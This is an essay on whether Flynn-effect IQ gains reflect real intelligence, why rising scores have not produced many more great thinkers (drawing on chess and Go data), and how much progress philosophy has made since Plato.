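Evidence that the links between skills have weakened is mixed. In Andrzejewski and colleagues' Austrian samples, scores rose on every part of the test, while the share of the differences that a single factor could explain fell from 90.8 percent in 2005 to 89.2 percent in 2018. Chance could easily produce a change that small. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) reports a clearer weakening, of up to 7 percent, in other Austrian data. Oberleiter and colleagues studied 204 Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers who took aptitude tests between 1992 and 2016. Most of their scores rose, but the links between the skills showed no systematic change. Highly selected recruits may differ from the general population, and 204 people are too few to reveal a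 small shift.

Weaker correlations between tests wouldn't settle the argument with Jensen because, as Giangrande and colleagues note, their strength depends on several things besides the average level of g. If every Austrian had gained 10 points on every part of the test, the correlations would not have changed.

Flynn agreed with Jensen that the gains were uneven, but he still thought they were real. People had become much better at particular things, such as sorting the world into abstract categories and taking hypothetical questions seriously. Giangrande and colleagues support Flynn by pointing out that the brain damage caused by iodine deficiency or by alcohol during pregnancy doesn't match the g loadings closely either, yet nobody denies that the damage is real. The same researchers also argue that intelligence may be broader than g.

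This also resolves the puzzle about 1900, because a score of 70 meant something different then. A person who scores 70 today has usually grown up with schools, screens and tests, and still finds abstract questions very hard. A farmer in 1900 could have got the same score through lack of practice with such questions, even if he had easily learned to repair a plough.

Whether people became more intelligent depends partly on the definition. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. By that standard, a population that can reason about unfamiliar abstractions has probably gained some intelligence, since it can follow a statistical argument or learn to program. The answer may be different if intelligence is the efficiency of learning, as Chollet proposes. If young people in 1990 did better at matrices because they had spent more years on similar material,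 they had more skill but may have learned no faster than their grandparents. To settle this, a study would have to give both generations the same amount of practice, not just compare their scores.

People most likely gained real skills, and better health probably also raised the underlying ability of those whom poor health would have held back. But the gain in general intelligence was most likely much smaller than 30 points, which would help explain why the rise in scores brought no obvious surge of great thinkers.

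### What a plateau in scores can show

Norwegian men born in 1991 scored lower on average than those born in 1975, so they clearly hadn't reached the highest average that Norwegians could achieve on that test. A ceiling doesn't explain the decline well, because an average that had reached its ceiling would level off rather than fall.

A plateau in average IQ is also poor evidence that human intelligence has reached its maximum, because many people still score far above the average. Similarly, average height stops rising once nearly all children are well fed, though many people are still taller than average. In both cases, the plateau may mean only that a country has already made the improvements that helped most.

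If human biology limited further gains, the most able people should stop improving first. But Winter and colleagues describe a study of more than 10,000 American adolescents in which scores on matrices rose by about 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70. Studies elsewhere have found larger gains among low scorers. A biological limit could produce that pattern, but so could better nutrition, or a test with too few hard questions to record improvement at the top.

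Flat scores would be a more convincing sign of a limit if the test passed the check for measurement invariance, had enough hard questions for the most able people, and was given over a period when schooling and health kept improving. If scores then stayed flat at every level of ability, better schools and health would probably have stopped making people more intelligent. A drug, a different way of teaching or a change in the brain itself might still do so.

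## If scores rose so much, why are there not many more great thinkers?

IQ scores rose by about 29 points in a century, yet few people would say that modern philosophers are far greater than Aristotle. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan argued on the blog Econlib that if higher scores meant greater intelligence, the best minds of the twentieth century should clearly surpass the best of any earlier century. He doubts that any of them was more intelligent than Plato, Aristotle, Descartes, Hume, Kant or the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss.

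Caplan adds that modern thinkers have advantages in this comparison. The population is much larger, so it should contain more exceptional people. Modern thinkers also inherit their predecessors' knowledge and can avoid their mistakes, and women now have far more chance to take part. If modern thinkers only match earlier ones despite these advantages, he suggests, the best of them may be less intelligent than their predecessors.

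The puzzle comes from three conflicting beliefs: the ablest people became more intelligent, greater intelligence produces greater thinking, and great thinking has become neither better nor more common. Caplan is inclined to give up the belief that intelligence rose. Someone who thinks the returns to intelligence are low would deny that more of it produces greater thinking. Or great thinking may have become more common without anyone noticing.

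### What a higher average does to the top

On a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, 0.135 percent of people score above 145. If everyone gains 15 points, 145 is two standard deviations above the average instead of three, and 2.28 percent of people exceed it, about 17 times as many. A school that had one such pupil a decade would then have one or two a year.

The increase is much smaller if low scorers gain more than high scorers, because the spread then narrows. With an average of 115 and a standard deviation of 12, only 0.62 percent score above 145, less than five times as many as before. Further up, the gain disappears:

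(175 − 100) / 15 = (175 − 115) / 12 = 5

A score of 175 is five standard deviations above average on both curves, so about one person in 3.5 million reaches it in either generation. Nobody knows whether ability follows a bell curve that far from the average. But if great thinkers are people who score this high, a large rise in the average could leave their share of the population unchanged.

Population growth also raises the level of the very best only modestly. If the population grows eightfold and the inclusion of women doubles the number of candidates, there are 16 times as many people at any given level. But the ablest of 16 billion people would typically be only 6 or 7 IQ points above the ablest of one billion. The spread of education could matter more, since going from a million educated people to a billion would raise the expected IQ of the ablest by about 19 points. Still, a world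 with many more people at Gauss's level need not contain anyone far above him, and Caplan compares the best individuals.

### Did the ablest people gain?

Caplan favors better nutrition as the explanation. Great thinkers of the past mostly came from well-fed families, so better food would have done little for people like them. If hunger and disease took 30 IQ points from half the population and none from the other half, ending them would raise the average by 15 points. But it would only double the number of people above 145, because nearly all of those people already came from the healthy half.

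He then quotes evidence against this solution from James Flynn, who had scores across the full range in seven countries. In Denmark, Spain and Norway, the gains were larger in the lower half or almost entirely within it. In France, the Netherlands and the United States, they were uniform across the range, and Flynn treated Britain as a special case. Flynn also found no sign that the spread of scores was narrowing in Belgium, Argentina, Sweden, Canada, New Zealand or Estonia.

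Teasdale (2008) warns that comparing averages can hide differences in how much scores rose at different levels. A textbook chart from Macmillan shows that in Denmark, scores near the bottom of the range rose considerably while scores near the top hardly moved. The rise in the Danish average was therefore no reason to expect many more brilliant students.

The highest-scoring American children did improve. *The Flynn effect puzzle* (Wai and Putallaz, 2011) examined about 1.7 million scores from tests that able pupils took between 1981 and 2010, several years earlier than usual. The top 5 percent gained about as fast as the general population, mainly in mathematics. *The Flynn effect for fluid IQ may not generalize to all ages* (Platt, Keyes and colleagues, 2019) also found gains among high-scoring American adolescents. But in Britain, the number of high scorers seems to have fallen sharply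 on three tests based on Jean Piaget's stages of children's reasoning, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Flynn effect in reverse does the rot start at the top?*

Top mathematics scores can also change for reasons other than ability. *Studying Intellectual Outliers* reports that the ratio of boys to girls among extremely high scorers fell dramatically within 30 years. Genes don't change that fast, so teaching, encouragement or opportunity must have affected who reached the top. The same influences could have raised everyone's scores. Even a real gain among the top 5 percent is weak evidence of a gain among the top one in a million.

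### Habits that Gauss already had

If Flynn was right that the gains came from new habits of thought, scores could rise at every level without producing more great thinkers. Econlib (2007) quotes him as writing that our grandparents would not seem dull in conversation and could discuss novels and current affairs with as wide a vocabulary as ours.

Aristotle wrote the earliest surviving system of formal logic, and Gauss spent his life on abstract problems. Mass schooling gave millions of people a habit of abstract thinking that such scholars already had. Without measurement invariance, the same score can reflect different abilities in different generations, so the calculation that gave 17 times as many people above 145 does not count people of equal ability.

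This explanation fits the results from France and the United States better than nutrition does, because it allows for gains throughout the range of scores. It also implies that the additional high scorers should do better at tasks close to what they practiced, but not at inventing a new branch of mathematics.

### Fame, rank and other careers

In *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, counted acclaimed artists and scientists using lists of the people experts rate most highly. Their number rose between 1400 and 1950. Relative to population, there were about 50 percent more acclaimed artists from 1450 to 1650 than in later centuries, while the rate for scientists seems to have risen. A clear decline appears only when Karnofsky divides by the number of people who had the education and health to compete, which he admits is very hard to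 estimate.

So on a simple count, acclaimed thinkers did become more common. But the counts can't test the effect of rising IQ scores, because most people who were famous by 1950 were born before 1910, when the measured rise had barely begun. Experts may also favor the past, a bias Karnofsky later thought he had underrated (*Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*).

Fame goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* compares innovation to mining, in that if one person hadn't dug up an idea, someone else could have. Someone as able as Gauss can't become famous today for discovering the theorems he already found, and the easiest discoveries tend to be made early. Fame also depends on rank, so a list of the hundred greatest mathematicians includes only a hundred people, even if more deserve a place.

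Scott Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Hoel On Aristocratic Tutoring* that physics has so many brilliant people that nobody notices one more, while artificial intelligence, a younger field, has acknowledged giants such as Geoffrey Hinton. If he is right, celebrated geniuses should cluster in young fields in every century. His examples fit this prediction, but he chose them from fields he knows well.

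Alexander was replying to the writer Erik Hoel, who blames the apparent shortage of geniuses on the disappearance of the private tutors aristocrats hired for their children. Alexander says that Newton, Darwin and Pasteur had no such tutors as children. Even if half of all past geniuses owed everything to tutoring, its end would only halve their number. With a 17-fold increase in potential geniuses, there would still be more than eight times as many as before.

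Finance and programming may have drawn some very able people away from science and philosophy, as one of Caplan's readers suggested, but probably not enough to cancel a 17-fold increase in their number. That would require 16 out of every 17 to leave. In Sweden, Böhm and colleagues found that people in finance had become much better paid but no more talented.

### Chess and Go across the generations

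Caplan admits that his case rests on his personal impression of past thinkers, and other readers have different impressions. One commenter recalled finding errors in Plato, Hume and Kant while at high school, and being baffled by twentieth-century philosophers. Another asked which of Gauss's works Caplan had read. A better comparison would use a task that has stayed the same and has an objective score.

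Medal counts from the International Mathematical Olympiad can't show whether contestants have improved, because the contest sets new problems every year and awards medals by rank. Chess is better suited to measuring improvement, because its rules have been stable since the nineteenth century and programs far stronger than any person can now grade every move in old games.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, uses such programs to estimate what rating a player's moves deserve. *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023) compares his estimates with ratings that another researcher calculated from game results. Paul Morphy and Wilhelm Steinitz, the great players of the nineteenth century, rate well over 2700 on their results, like today's champions, but below 2500 on their moves. Ratings based on results measure how far they stood above their contemporaries, some of whom were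 weak. *Better than ever* (Soltis, 2012) mentions that one of Morphy's tournament opponents played at a 1194 level, which is ordinary for a casual player today.

The best players of the twentieth century compare much better with modern ones. A forum discussion, *Reasons to believe there's FIDE rating "inflation"?*, lists Regan's rating estimates for outstanding performances: 2936 for José Raúl Capablanca in New York in 1927, 2921 for Bobby Fischer in 1971 and 2983 for Magnus Carlsen in London in 2011. At these levels, Carlsen's 47-point lead over Capablanca means he would take about 57 percent of the points between them. The estimates are rough because the events were short, but the gap is small for 84 years of progress.

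The number of elite chess players has grown greatly. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, count only two players, Fischer and Anatoly Karpov, who had reached an official rating of 2700 by 1981. The correct count is probably three, since Mikhail Tal reached 2705 in 1980. In November 2011, 47 players were rated at least 2700. Ratings don't seem to have become easier to earn, since Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, found that a given rating had reflected much the same quality of play over time. Comparing only Fischer with Carlsen would miss this growth, and Caplan's comparison of the greatest philosophers could miss a similar change.

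Better chess play doesn't have to mean greater intelligence. *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) studied world chess champions and their opponents. LMU's *Better than our predecessors* (2020) reports that, in more than 24,000 games from 1890 to 2014, later-born players chose the best move more often than earlier ones had at the same age. Players born after the 1970s did about 8 percent better than those born around the 1870s, according to the World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit* (2020). But Strittmatter and colleagues note that greater experience could explain the improvement.

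The timing also suggests that knowledge mattered more than ability. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, graded the moves of each year's top 20 players from 1985 to 2021. In one of their models, accuracy was flat until the mid-to-late 1990s, rose until the early 2010s and then levelled off, although they found no sudden jump. The rise began as powerful home computers and the internet gave players strong practice partners and millions of recorded games, when IQ scores had already been rising for decades.

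Go provides a cleaner test. Bilalić and colleagues describe research in which the quality of players' moves stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning became available. Within two years it had risen by about two percentage points. Korean players who couldn't use the program because they were doing military service did not improve significantly. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, players also became much more inventive in their opening moves. Nobody's intelligence changed that quickly, so some of the best players in the world had stopped improving because they lacked knowledge they were able to use.

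### Low returns, or smaller gains than the scores suggest?

If low returns to intelligence explain Caplan's puzzle, the world now has many more people as able as Gauss, but they achieve little more than their less able colleagues. That is hard to reconcile with evidence that, even within the top 1 percent, mathematically gifted children with higher scores achieved more later in life. These children grew up to work in the same decades, so unlike thinkers from different centuries, they faced the same undiscovered ideas.

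The lack of many more great thinkers is therefore weak evidence that greater intelligence brings low returns. It is stronger evidence that a 15-point rise in scores does not mean 17 times as many people with Gauss's potential, since practice can raise scores across the whole range and better health can raise the average without doing much for the top. Even that evidence is only moderately strong, because the number of people close to the best can multiply while the best hardly change, as in chess.

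Anyone arguing that greater intelligence brings low returns would first have to show that ability at the very top had risen. At 18, Gauss worked out how to construct a regular 17-sided polygon with only a ruler and compass, a problem unsolved since antiquity. If many more 18-year-olds could now do the same with only the knowledge he had, top ability would have risen, and the lack of many more great thinkers would need explaining. But students today learn the mathematics behind his construction in university courses, so their success would not be comparable with his.

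## How much progress has philosophy made?

Philosophy needs no telescopes or clinical trials, which makes it a natural place to look for a limit on intelligence itself. But no computer can grade a philosopher's arguments the way it can grade chess moves. Whether philosophers have advanced since Plato depends on what one counts as progress, and philosophers disagree about that too.

### Counting agreement

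Pessimists usually measure philosophy's progress by agreement. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), David Chalmers argues that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions, such as how the mind relates to the body, whether people have free will and what makes actions right. He defines the big questions as those that philosophers of a given time would list as such. He defines convergence as the growth in agreement between two dates, and counts it as large if it matches the growth in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period.

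One way to measure agreement, which Chalmers mentions, is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If philosophers answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, a random pair would disagree half the time, and alpha would be 0. If 60 percent favor one answer, a random pair disagrees 48 percent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.48/0.50, or only 0.04. Alpha rises to 0.36 when 80 percent favor one answer and 0.81 when 95 percent do.

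Chalmers's argument has two premises. The empirical premise is that philosophers have not converged much on the big questions. The bridging premise is that if they have not converged much, they have not converged much on the truth either. The bridging premise could be false, because "much" means "as much as scientists". If scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods, philosophers could agree less than scientists and still have converged more on the truth. Few people believe that about science, so the argument depends mainly on the empirical premise.

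To support this claim, Chalmers compares a list of problems in mathematics with one in philosophy. In 1900 David Hilbert announced 23 mathematical problems for the coming century. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* asks, among other things, whether material objects exist and why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the book's problems, and they have come close on almost none.

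The gap has since widened. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is part of Hilbert's eighth problem (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). No answer to any of Russell's questions has won over the experts, even after a century.

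The comparison is a little unfair. Hilbert chose problems that he expected mathematicians to solve, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions that people had failed to answer for centuries. As Chalmers says, a better test would use surveys of every field from 1809 and 1909, but nobody conducted any. Still, the choice of lists is unlikely to explain why ten of Hilbert's problems have been solved and none of Russell's.

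### What philosophers believe

Philosophers were surveyed about their views in 2009 and 2020. For the first PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and Chalmers put 30 questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 47 percent replied. Only one view, that the external world exists and people can know about it, had more than 80 percent support. Three more, including atheism, had over 70 percent. On 23 of the 30 questions, the most popular view had less than 60 percent.

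Fifty-seven percent accepted or leaned toward physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and 27 percent rejected it. The rest gave some other answer. Among those who took a side, alpha is about 0.13.

The 2020 survey repeated all 30 questions, so answers from similar departments can be compared between the two surveys. The biggest swing, meaning the change in an answer's support relative to the other answers to the same question, was 7.5 points. It went against the view that the standard for knowing something is the same in every context. Several other large swings favored minority views, which reduced agreement. Among people who took both surveys, most swings were below 2 points.

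Small changes over a period as short as eleven years can add up. The view that free will is compatible with a world in which earlier causes fix every event gained 3.5 points, and at that rate it would gain more than 30 in a century. But opinion can also turn back. In 1951, W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between statements that are true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Many philosophers gave up the distinction in the decades that followed, but by 2009, 65 percent accepted it.

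In the 2020 survey, about 47 percent of respondents thought philosophy had made a little progress, 42 percent a lot, and 4 percent none. On a separate question, 56 percent thought there was a lot of philosophical knowledge. Chalmers had expected almost everyone deeply involved in philosophy to find its progress disappointing, but Keren points out in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy* that these answers don't support his expectation. Philosophers have an interest in thinking well of their field, and only 23 percent of those invited completed the survey. But someone can consistently believe that philosophers know a lot and that they haven't settled the big questions, if most of their knowledge concerns smaller ones.

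### Old problems and their successors

A survey of the questions philosophers debate today could also miss those they have already answered. Daniel Stoljar argues in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* (2017) that philosophers have solved the mind-body problem in the form René Descartes gave it in the seventeenth century. Descartes believed that matter is just extension in space. He had a clear idea of extension from geometry and saw nothing in it that could produce thought, so he concluded that the mind is not material. Later scientists and philosophers decided that matter is something that fills space, and that the nature of this something is an open question. On this view, Descartes's argument fails because nobody understands matter well enough to know that it could never think.

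Stoljar says the same of David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that seeing only green emeralds never makes it rational to conclude that all emeralds are green. His argument assumes that a conclusion is rational only if the evidence guarantees it. Most philosophers now reject that assumption, since evidence can make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

Philosophers still argue about successors to both problems, namely whether consciousness is physical and what justifies induction. Stoljar replies that these are new questions on an old topic. A historian who shows that the First World War caused the Second has made progress, even though someone can now ask what caused the First. Slezak (2018), in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, objects that Stoljar avoids the historical evidence, and that some controversies about the mind are essentially the same as they were in the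 seventeenth century.

Stoljar's examples are good evidence that philosophers can defeat a famous argument, but weaker evidence that they can answer the question behind it. Descartes wanted to know whether the mind is something more than matter, and philosophers were still divided on that in the 2009 survey. Even if Hume dropped his demand for a guarantee, he could still ask why past green emeralds make it probable that the next one will be green.

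### Knowing what is false

Many of the most widely accepted results in philosophy are negative. In 1963, for example, Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the popular theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In a well-known case of the same kind, a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and concludes that it is noon. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most philosophers would say that she doesn't know the time.

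Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone in the field regards as successful, and the great majority of the suggestions were arguments against fairly specific views. One targeted simple versions of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. These versions seem to imply that a surgeon should kill a healthy person whose organs would save several patients. Utilitarians responded with more refined versions, so the argument ruled out only the simple ones.

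Not everyone accepts even Gettier's result. In 2020, 24 percent of those who answered a survey question on the subject accepted or leaned toward the view that knowledge is justified true belief, though some may have meant an unusually strict kind of justification.

Stoljar considers negative results no less valuable than positive ones. Hume's problem, for example, arises because three claims conflict: that reasonable beliefs about the world must come from perception or follow from it with certainty, that beliefs about tomorrow do neither, and that some beliefs about tomorrow are reasonable. So any solution has to reject at least one of these claims.

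Mathematicians also celebrate negative answers. Hilbert's tenth problem asked for a general way to tell whether equations of a certain type have whole-number solutions. Quanta Magazine's *New Proofs Probe the Limits of Mathematical Truth* (2025) recounts how Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that none exists. Globes' *As AI cos make math breakthroughs not everyone is cheering* reports that an OpenAI model has since proved the same for solutions that may be fractions. But these proofs settle whether a method exists, while Gettier's cases show that one account of knowledge is wrong without showing what knowledge is.

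### Questions that left philosophy

Physics, psychology, economics and linguistics all grew partly out of philosophy, so judging philosophy only by the questions it still has understates its progress. Suppose philosophers start a century with ten big questions, settle three, and hand each to a new university department. A survey of the remaining seven would find no convergence. Timothy Williamson (2005) expects this to continue, because philosophers tolerate so much dissent that someone can always challenge a solution and still count as doing philosophy. Progress therefore tends to appear as a new discipline where people tolerate less dissent, such as formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning.

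Chalmers accepts part of this explanation. But he thinks the new fields have settled only a small share of the big questions of 1809 or 1909, so crediting philosophy with their answers would add little to its progress. Psychologists, for example, have learned a great deal about memory and perception without settling how mind and body are related. His estimate is a judgement, since nobody has listed the questions and counted, but the survey answers on mind and free will are consistent with it.

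### Aristotle goes back to school

Eric Dietrich (2011) argues in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* that the field has not advanced at all. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university. Aristotle faints from shock in a physics lecture, and again in cosmology and biology. But in a metaphysics class, he understands exactly what the professor is talking about and raises his hand to correct some errors.

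The result depends on which class Aristotle attends, since he would need a lot of help in one on modern logic. Dietrich concedes that today's metaphysicians use logics that Aristotle couldn't have imagined, but he regards this as keeping up to date rather than progress, because the new tools have not produced theories that most philosophers accept as true. So his denial of progress holds only if progress requires an accepted theory.

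In an ethics class, Aristotle would also discover that his defense of slavery no longer has supporters. Dietrich agrees that this is progress but credits activists and political leaders. He thinks philosophers, with a few exceptions such as John Stuart Mill on women's rights, had to catch up. Chalmers likewise suggests that philosophers' eventual agreement that all people are equal reflected a change in society. If so, moral change is poor evidence that philosophical argument can produce agreement.

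Dietrich adds that philosophers agree that slavery is wrong but not on why. Similarly, in the 2020 survey, about 75 percent of those who answered considered capital punishment impermissible, but support for the three main theories of ethics was split almost evenly, at 37, 32 and 31 percent, with some people choosing more than one.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Suppose an infallible oracle announced that there are objective moral truths and said nothing more. Philosophers would all agree that such truths exist, but they would understand morality no better than before. Keren argues that the main goal of philosophy is to understand its problems, and that people can get better at this without agreeing on the answers. Many philosophers share this goal. When asked in 2020 about the most important aim of philosophy, 56 percent chose understanding and 42 percent chose truth or knowledge, and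 they could choose both.

Chalmers grants that philosophers now understand the big questions much better than they used to. A student today can learn in a term which objections each theory of free will faces and what its defenders must concede to answer them, which took philosophers centuries to work out. But he suspects that most people enter philosophy hoping for answers, and that settling for understanding means aiming lower. Understanding is also much harder to measure than agreement, so philosophers could go on claiming progress after it had stopped.

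Agreement might not be a sign of truth. Julia Smith's *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (2024) starts from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time when each person has a 60 percent chance of being right, but only about 2 percent of the time when each has a 40 percent chance.

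Smith thinks that on many questions there is no good reason to believe philosophers are more likely to be right than wrong. People tend to favor evidence for what they already believe, and studies suggest that high intelligence doesn't prevent this. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, and each side was more convinced by the one that supported its own view.

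If Smith is right, a future consensus among philosophers would prove little, but disagreement would still be informative. The mind can't be both wholly physical and not wholly physical, so unless the question rests on a confusion, at least 27 percent of the philosophers surveyed in 2009 were wrong about it.

Grace Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, asks whether agreement among philosophers would be desirable. She describes two communities of philosophers, both large, long-lived and busy. Nearly everyone in the first agrees on the big questions, while each generation in the second overturns the views of the last. Helton finds it natural to think that something has gone wrong in the first. She concludes that either such agreement is a sign of a defect, or philosophy's present methods are so crude that people can't imagine them leading a healthy community to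 agree.

People may have this intuition because they suspect that the first community punishes dissent. Mathematicians don't seem dogmatic when they agree about a theorem, because anyone with the training can check the proof. If philosophers had arguments that good, their agreement might seem just as healthy. Their lack of such arguments is closer to Helton's other possibility, which gives optimists little encouragement.

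Answers to the big questions have come very slowly. Chalmers's optimistic guess is that the share of philosophers with the right answers to the big questions of 1809 rose by 10 to 20 percentage points by 2009. At that rate, support for physicalism, if it is true, would take roughly another four to eight centuries to rise from 57 percent to 95 percent. Over the same two centuries, philosophers and mathematicians rebuilt logic, which had changed little in its essentials since Aristotle, and their work became part of the foundation of computer science.

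## Does slow progress in philosophy show a limit of the human mind?

Philosophers have argued about free will for more than two thousand years without settling the question. People may not be intelligent enough to answer such questions. But progress would be just as slow if the questions had no answers, if no evidence bore on them, or if philosophers gained more from disagreeing than from agreeing. In those cases, greater intelligence might not help.

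### How a theory survives an argument

Chalmers first considers the weakness of philosophical arguments. Philosophers rarely have premises that are both undeniable and strong enough to settle a large question. Mathematicians begin with axioms that almost nobody doubts, and scientists with observations that others can repeat, so both can reach surprising conclusions that their colleagues have to accept.

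Take a well-known argument against physicalism, which Chalmers himself defends. It concerns "zombies", exact physical copies of people that have no conscious experience.

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, physicalism is false.

Physicalists must reject at least one premise of the zombie argument, but they can choose which. In the 2009 survey, 16 percent of philosophers thought zombies inconceivable, 36 percent thought them conceivable but not possible, and 23 percent thought them possible.

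Rejecting a conclusion is easy partly because small doubts add up. When premises guarantee a conclusion, a person with consistent beliefs must obey the rule

doubt about the conclusion ≤ sum of the doubts about the premises

Suppose an argument has five premises, and an opponent is 95 percent sure that its conclusion is false. The opponent can stay consistent by giving each premise a 19 percent chance of being false, since 5 × 19 = 95. A neutral reader might give each premise a 10 percent chance of being false, so the two differ only slightly on any single premise. By contrast, if each of the five axioms in a mathematical proof has a one-in-a-million chance of being false, nobody can consistently give the theorem more than a five-in-a-million chance of being false.

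Chalmers observes that philosophers who are certain an argument's conclusion is false often work backwards to find a premise to reject. They sometimes have to give up a claim they had found plausible, but they seldom have to abandon their theory. Arguments eliminate crude versions of a theory and leave the refined ones. Arguments have more effect on people without firm views. Chalmers suspects that he and Andy Clark won more converts to the idea that the mind can extend beyond the head, for example into a notebook, than he ever won by arguing against physicalism.

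A more intelligent philosopher might make a premise harder to deny by showing that the denial conflicts with a person's other beliefs. Someone who rejects the second premise about zombies may rely on the same principle in an argument about free will without noticing. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros propose software that would trace such connections across hundreds or thousands of claims. They think AI tools could do as much for philosophy as writing did. Such software would need a larger memory than a philosopher has, but not better judgement. However, if denying a premise conflicts with nothing else a person believes, greater intelligence can't force them to accept it.

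Chalmers's impression is that the most able philosophers disagree about the big questions roughly as much as the rest do. In an essay that *Category Archives* quotes, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen asks how he can justify believing that free will is incompatible with determinism when David Lewis, whom he considered formidably intelligent, understood all his arguments for the view and still rejected it. This suggests that, within the human range, greater intelligence helps little with these questions. It is weak evidence about minds far above that range, because they could differ from Lewis's much more than his differed from an average philosopher's.

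### Seven explanations

The weakness of philosophical arguments also needs explaining, and Chalmers considers seven deeper causes. The most popular explanation among philosophers is that successful parts of the field become separate sciences. But this doesn't explain why the questions of physics became a science while the mind-body problem remained in philosophy. More intelligence might produce the necessary methods sooner, though few of the answers would be counted as progress in philosophy.

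Some questions may have no true answer. If no moral view is correct, people have no correct view to converge on, and a more intelligent person couldn't find one either. That person could at most establish that there is none. Chalmers has some sympathy with this explanation for ethics, but he doesn't find it plausible for philosophy as a whole. Even in ethics, philosophers haven't settled whether there are moral facts.

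Other disputes are about words. In 1907 William James described campers arguing about whether a man who circles a tree also goes round a squirrel that keeps to the opposite side of the trunk. The answer depends on what "round" means. Chalmers thinks many debates about free will have a large verbal element. Resolving verbal disputes takes patience more than brilliance, so they are poor evidence of a limit on intelligence. But Chalmers thinks a real disagreement about the mind-body problem would remain after everyone had defined their terms.

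Philosophy may also progress slowly because its questions are too far from any data. When evidence is missing, greater intelligence helps mainly by finding ways to get it. People sometimes misjudge when this is impossible. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, but about thirty years later astronomers were working it out from starlight. Nobody has proposed an instrument that could tell a zombie from a conscious person, though. Chalmers points out that distance from data can't be the whole explanation, because mathematics is just as remote from observation. That leaves the question of why philosophers have nothing that works like axioms.

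The philosophy profession may discourage agreement. Philosophers may get more credit for an original objection than for accepting a colleague's argument, and students tend to absorb their teachers' views. Chalmers connects the long unpopularity of the distinction between truths of definition and truths of fact with Quine's influence on graduate students. More intelligent philosophers with the same incentives would presumably write better objections rather than agree more. But scientists also have rivals and powerful professors, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that such pressures alone explain why the Human Genome Project produced agreement and work on the mind-body problem did not.

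The remaining possibility is that human minds have some psychological flaw that prevents them from recognising philosophical truths. Evolution may explain the flaw, since skill at metaphysics probably didn't help our ancestors survive. But abstract mathematics probably didn't help them either, and people have made great progress in it. If such a flaw does explain the slow progress, a mind without it would do better, but a more intelligent mind that shared it might only become better at defending its mistakes.

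Chalmers thinks all seven explanations may be partly correct. But only the psychological and evolutionary explanations place the main obstacle in the human mind, and he considers both incomplete until someone identifies the flaw and explains why it affects philosophy more than physics.

### Cognitive closure

In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) calls a question a "problem" for a creature that can in principle find the answer, and a "mystery" if the answer is just as natural but beyond the reach of the creature's mind. This limit is called cognitive closure. It depends on the kind of mind, so a mystery for one species could be something that children of another species work out early in life.

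McGinn imagines intelligent beings who cannot form the idea of empty space inside an object. They understand the gap between two stones but have to think of each stone as continuous all the way through. They cannot explain how an object can be compressed or divided, because in the story objects consist of atoms with gaps between them. They might decide that compression is a miracle or that objects don't really exist, although the explanation is elementary science to people. McGinn suggests that consciousness and free will baffle people in the same way, and that neither is strange in itself.

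*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) explains why McGinn thinks people have such a gap. In his view, people understand a thing by breaking it into basic elements and finding the laws by which they combine. This method works for an engine or a cell, but he believes that no combination of brain parts, understood this way, will ever add up to a conscious state. He believes the method also fails to explain the self and free will.

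As its title indicates, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* challenges the idea that a psychological limit must put a theory permanently out of people's reach. For example, nobody can comfortably picture a particle with no definite position, yet physicists wrote down quantum mechanics, tested it and used it to build lasers. People might likewise find the true theory of consciousness and still feel that it explains nothing.

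McGinn also compares the mind to a Swiss army knife, with a separate tool for each kind of task and perhaps none for philosophy. But he grants that people can use a tool for a job it doesn't suit. For instance, they might slowly work out a language that they could never pick up through their inborn language ability. Pérez finds McGinn's arguments from this picture of the mind inconclusive. Progress would be slow if the mind were badly suited to philosophy, but also if it were well suited and had no evidence. McGinn asked readers only to take his hypothesis seriously.

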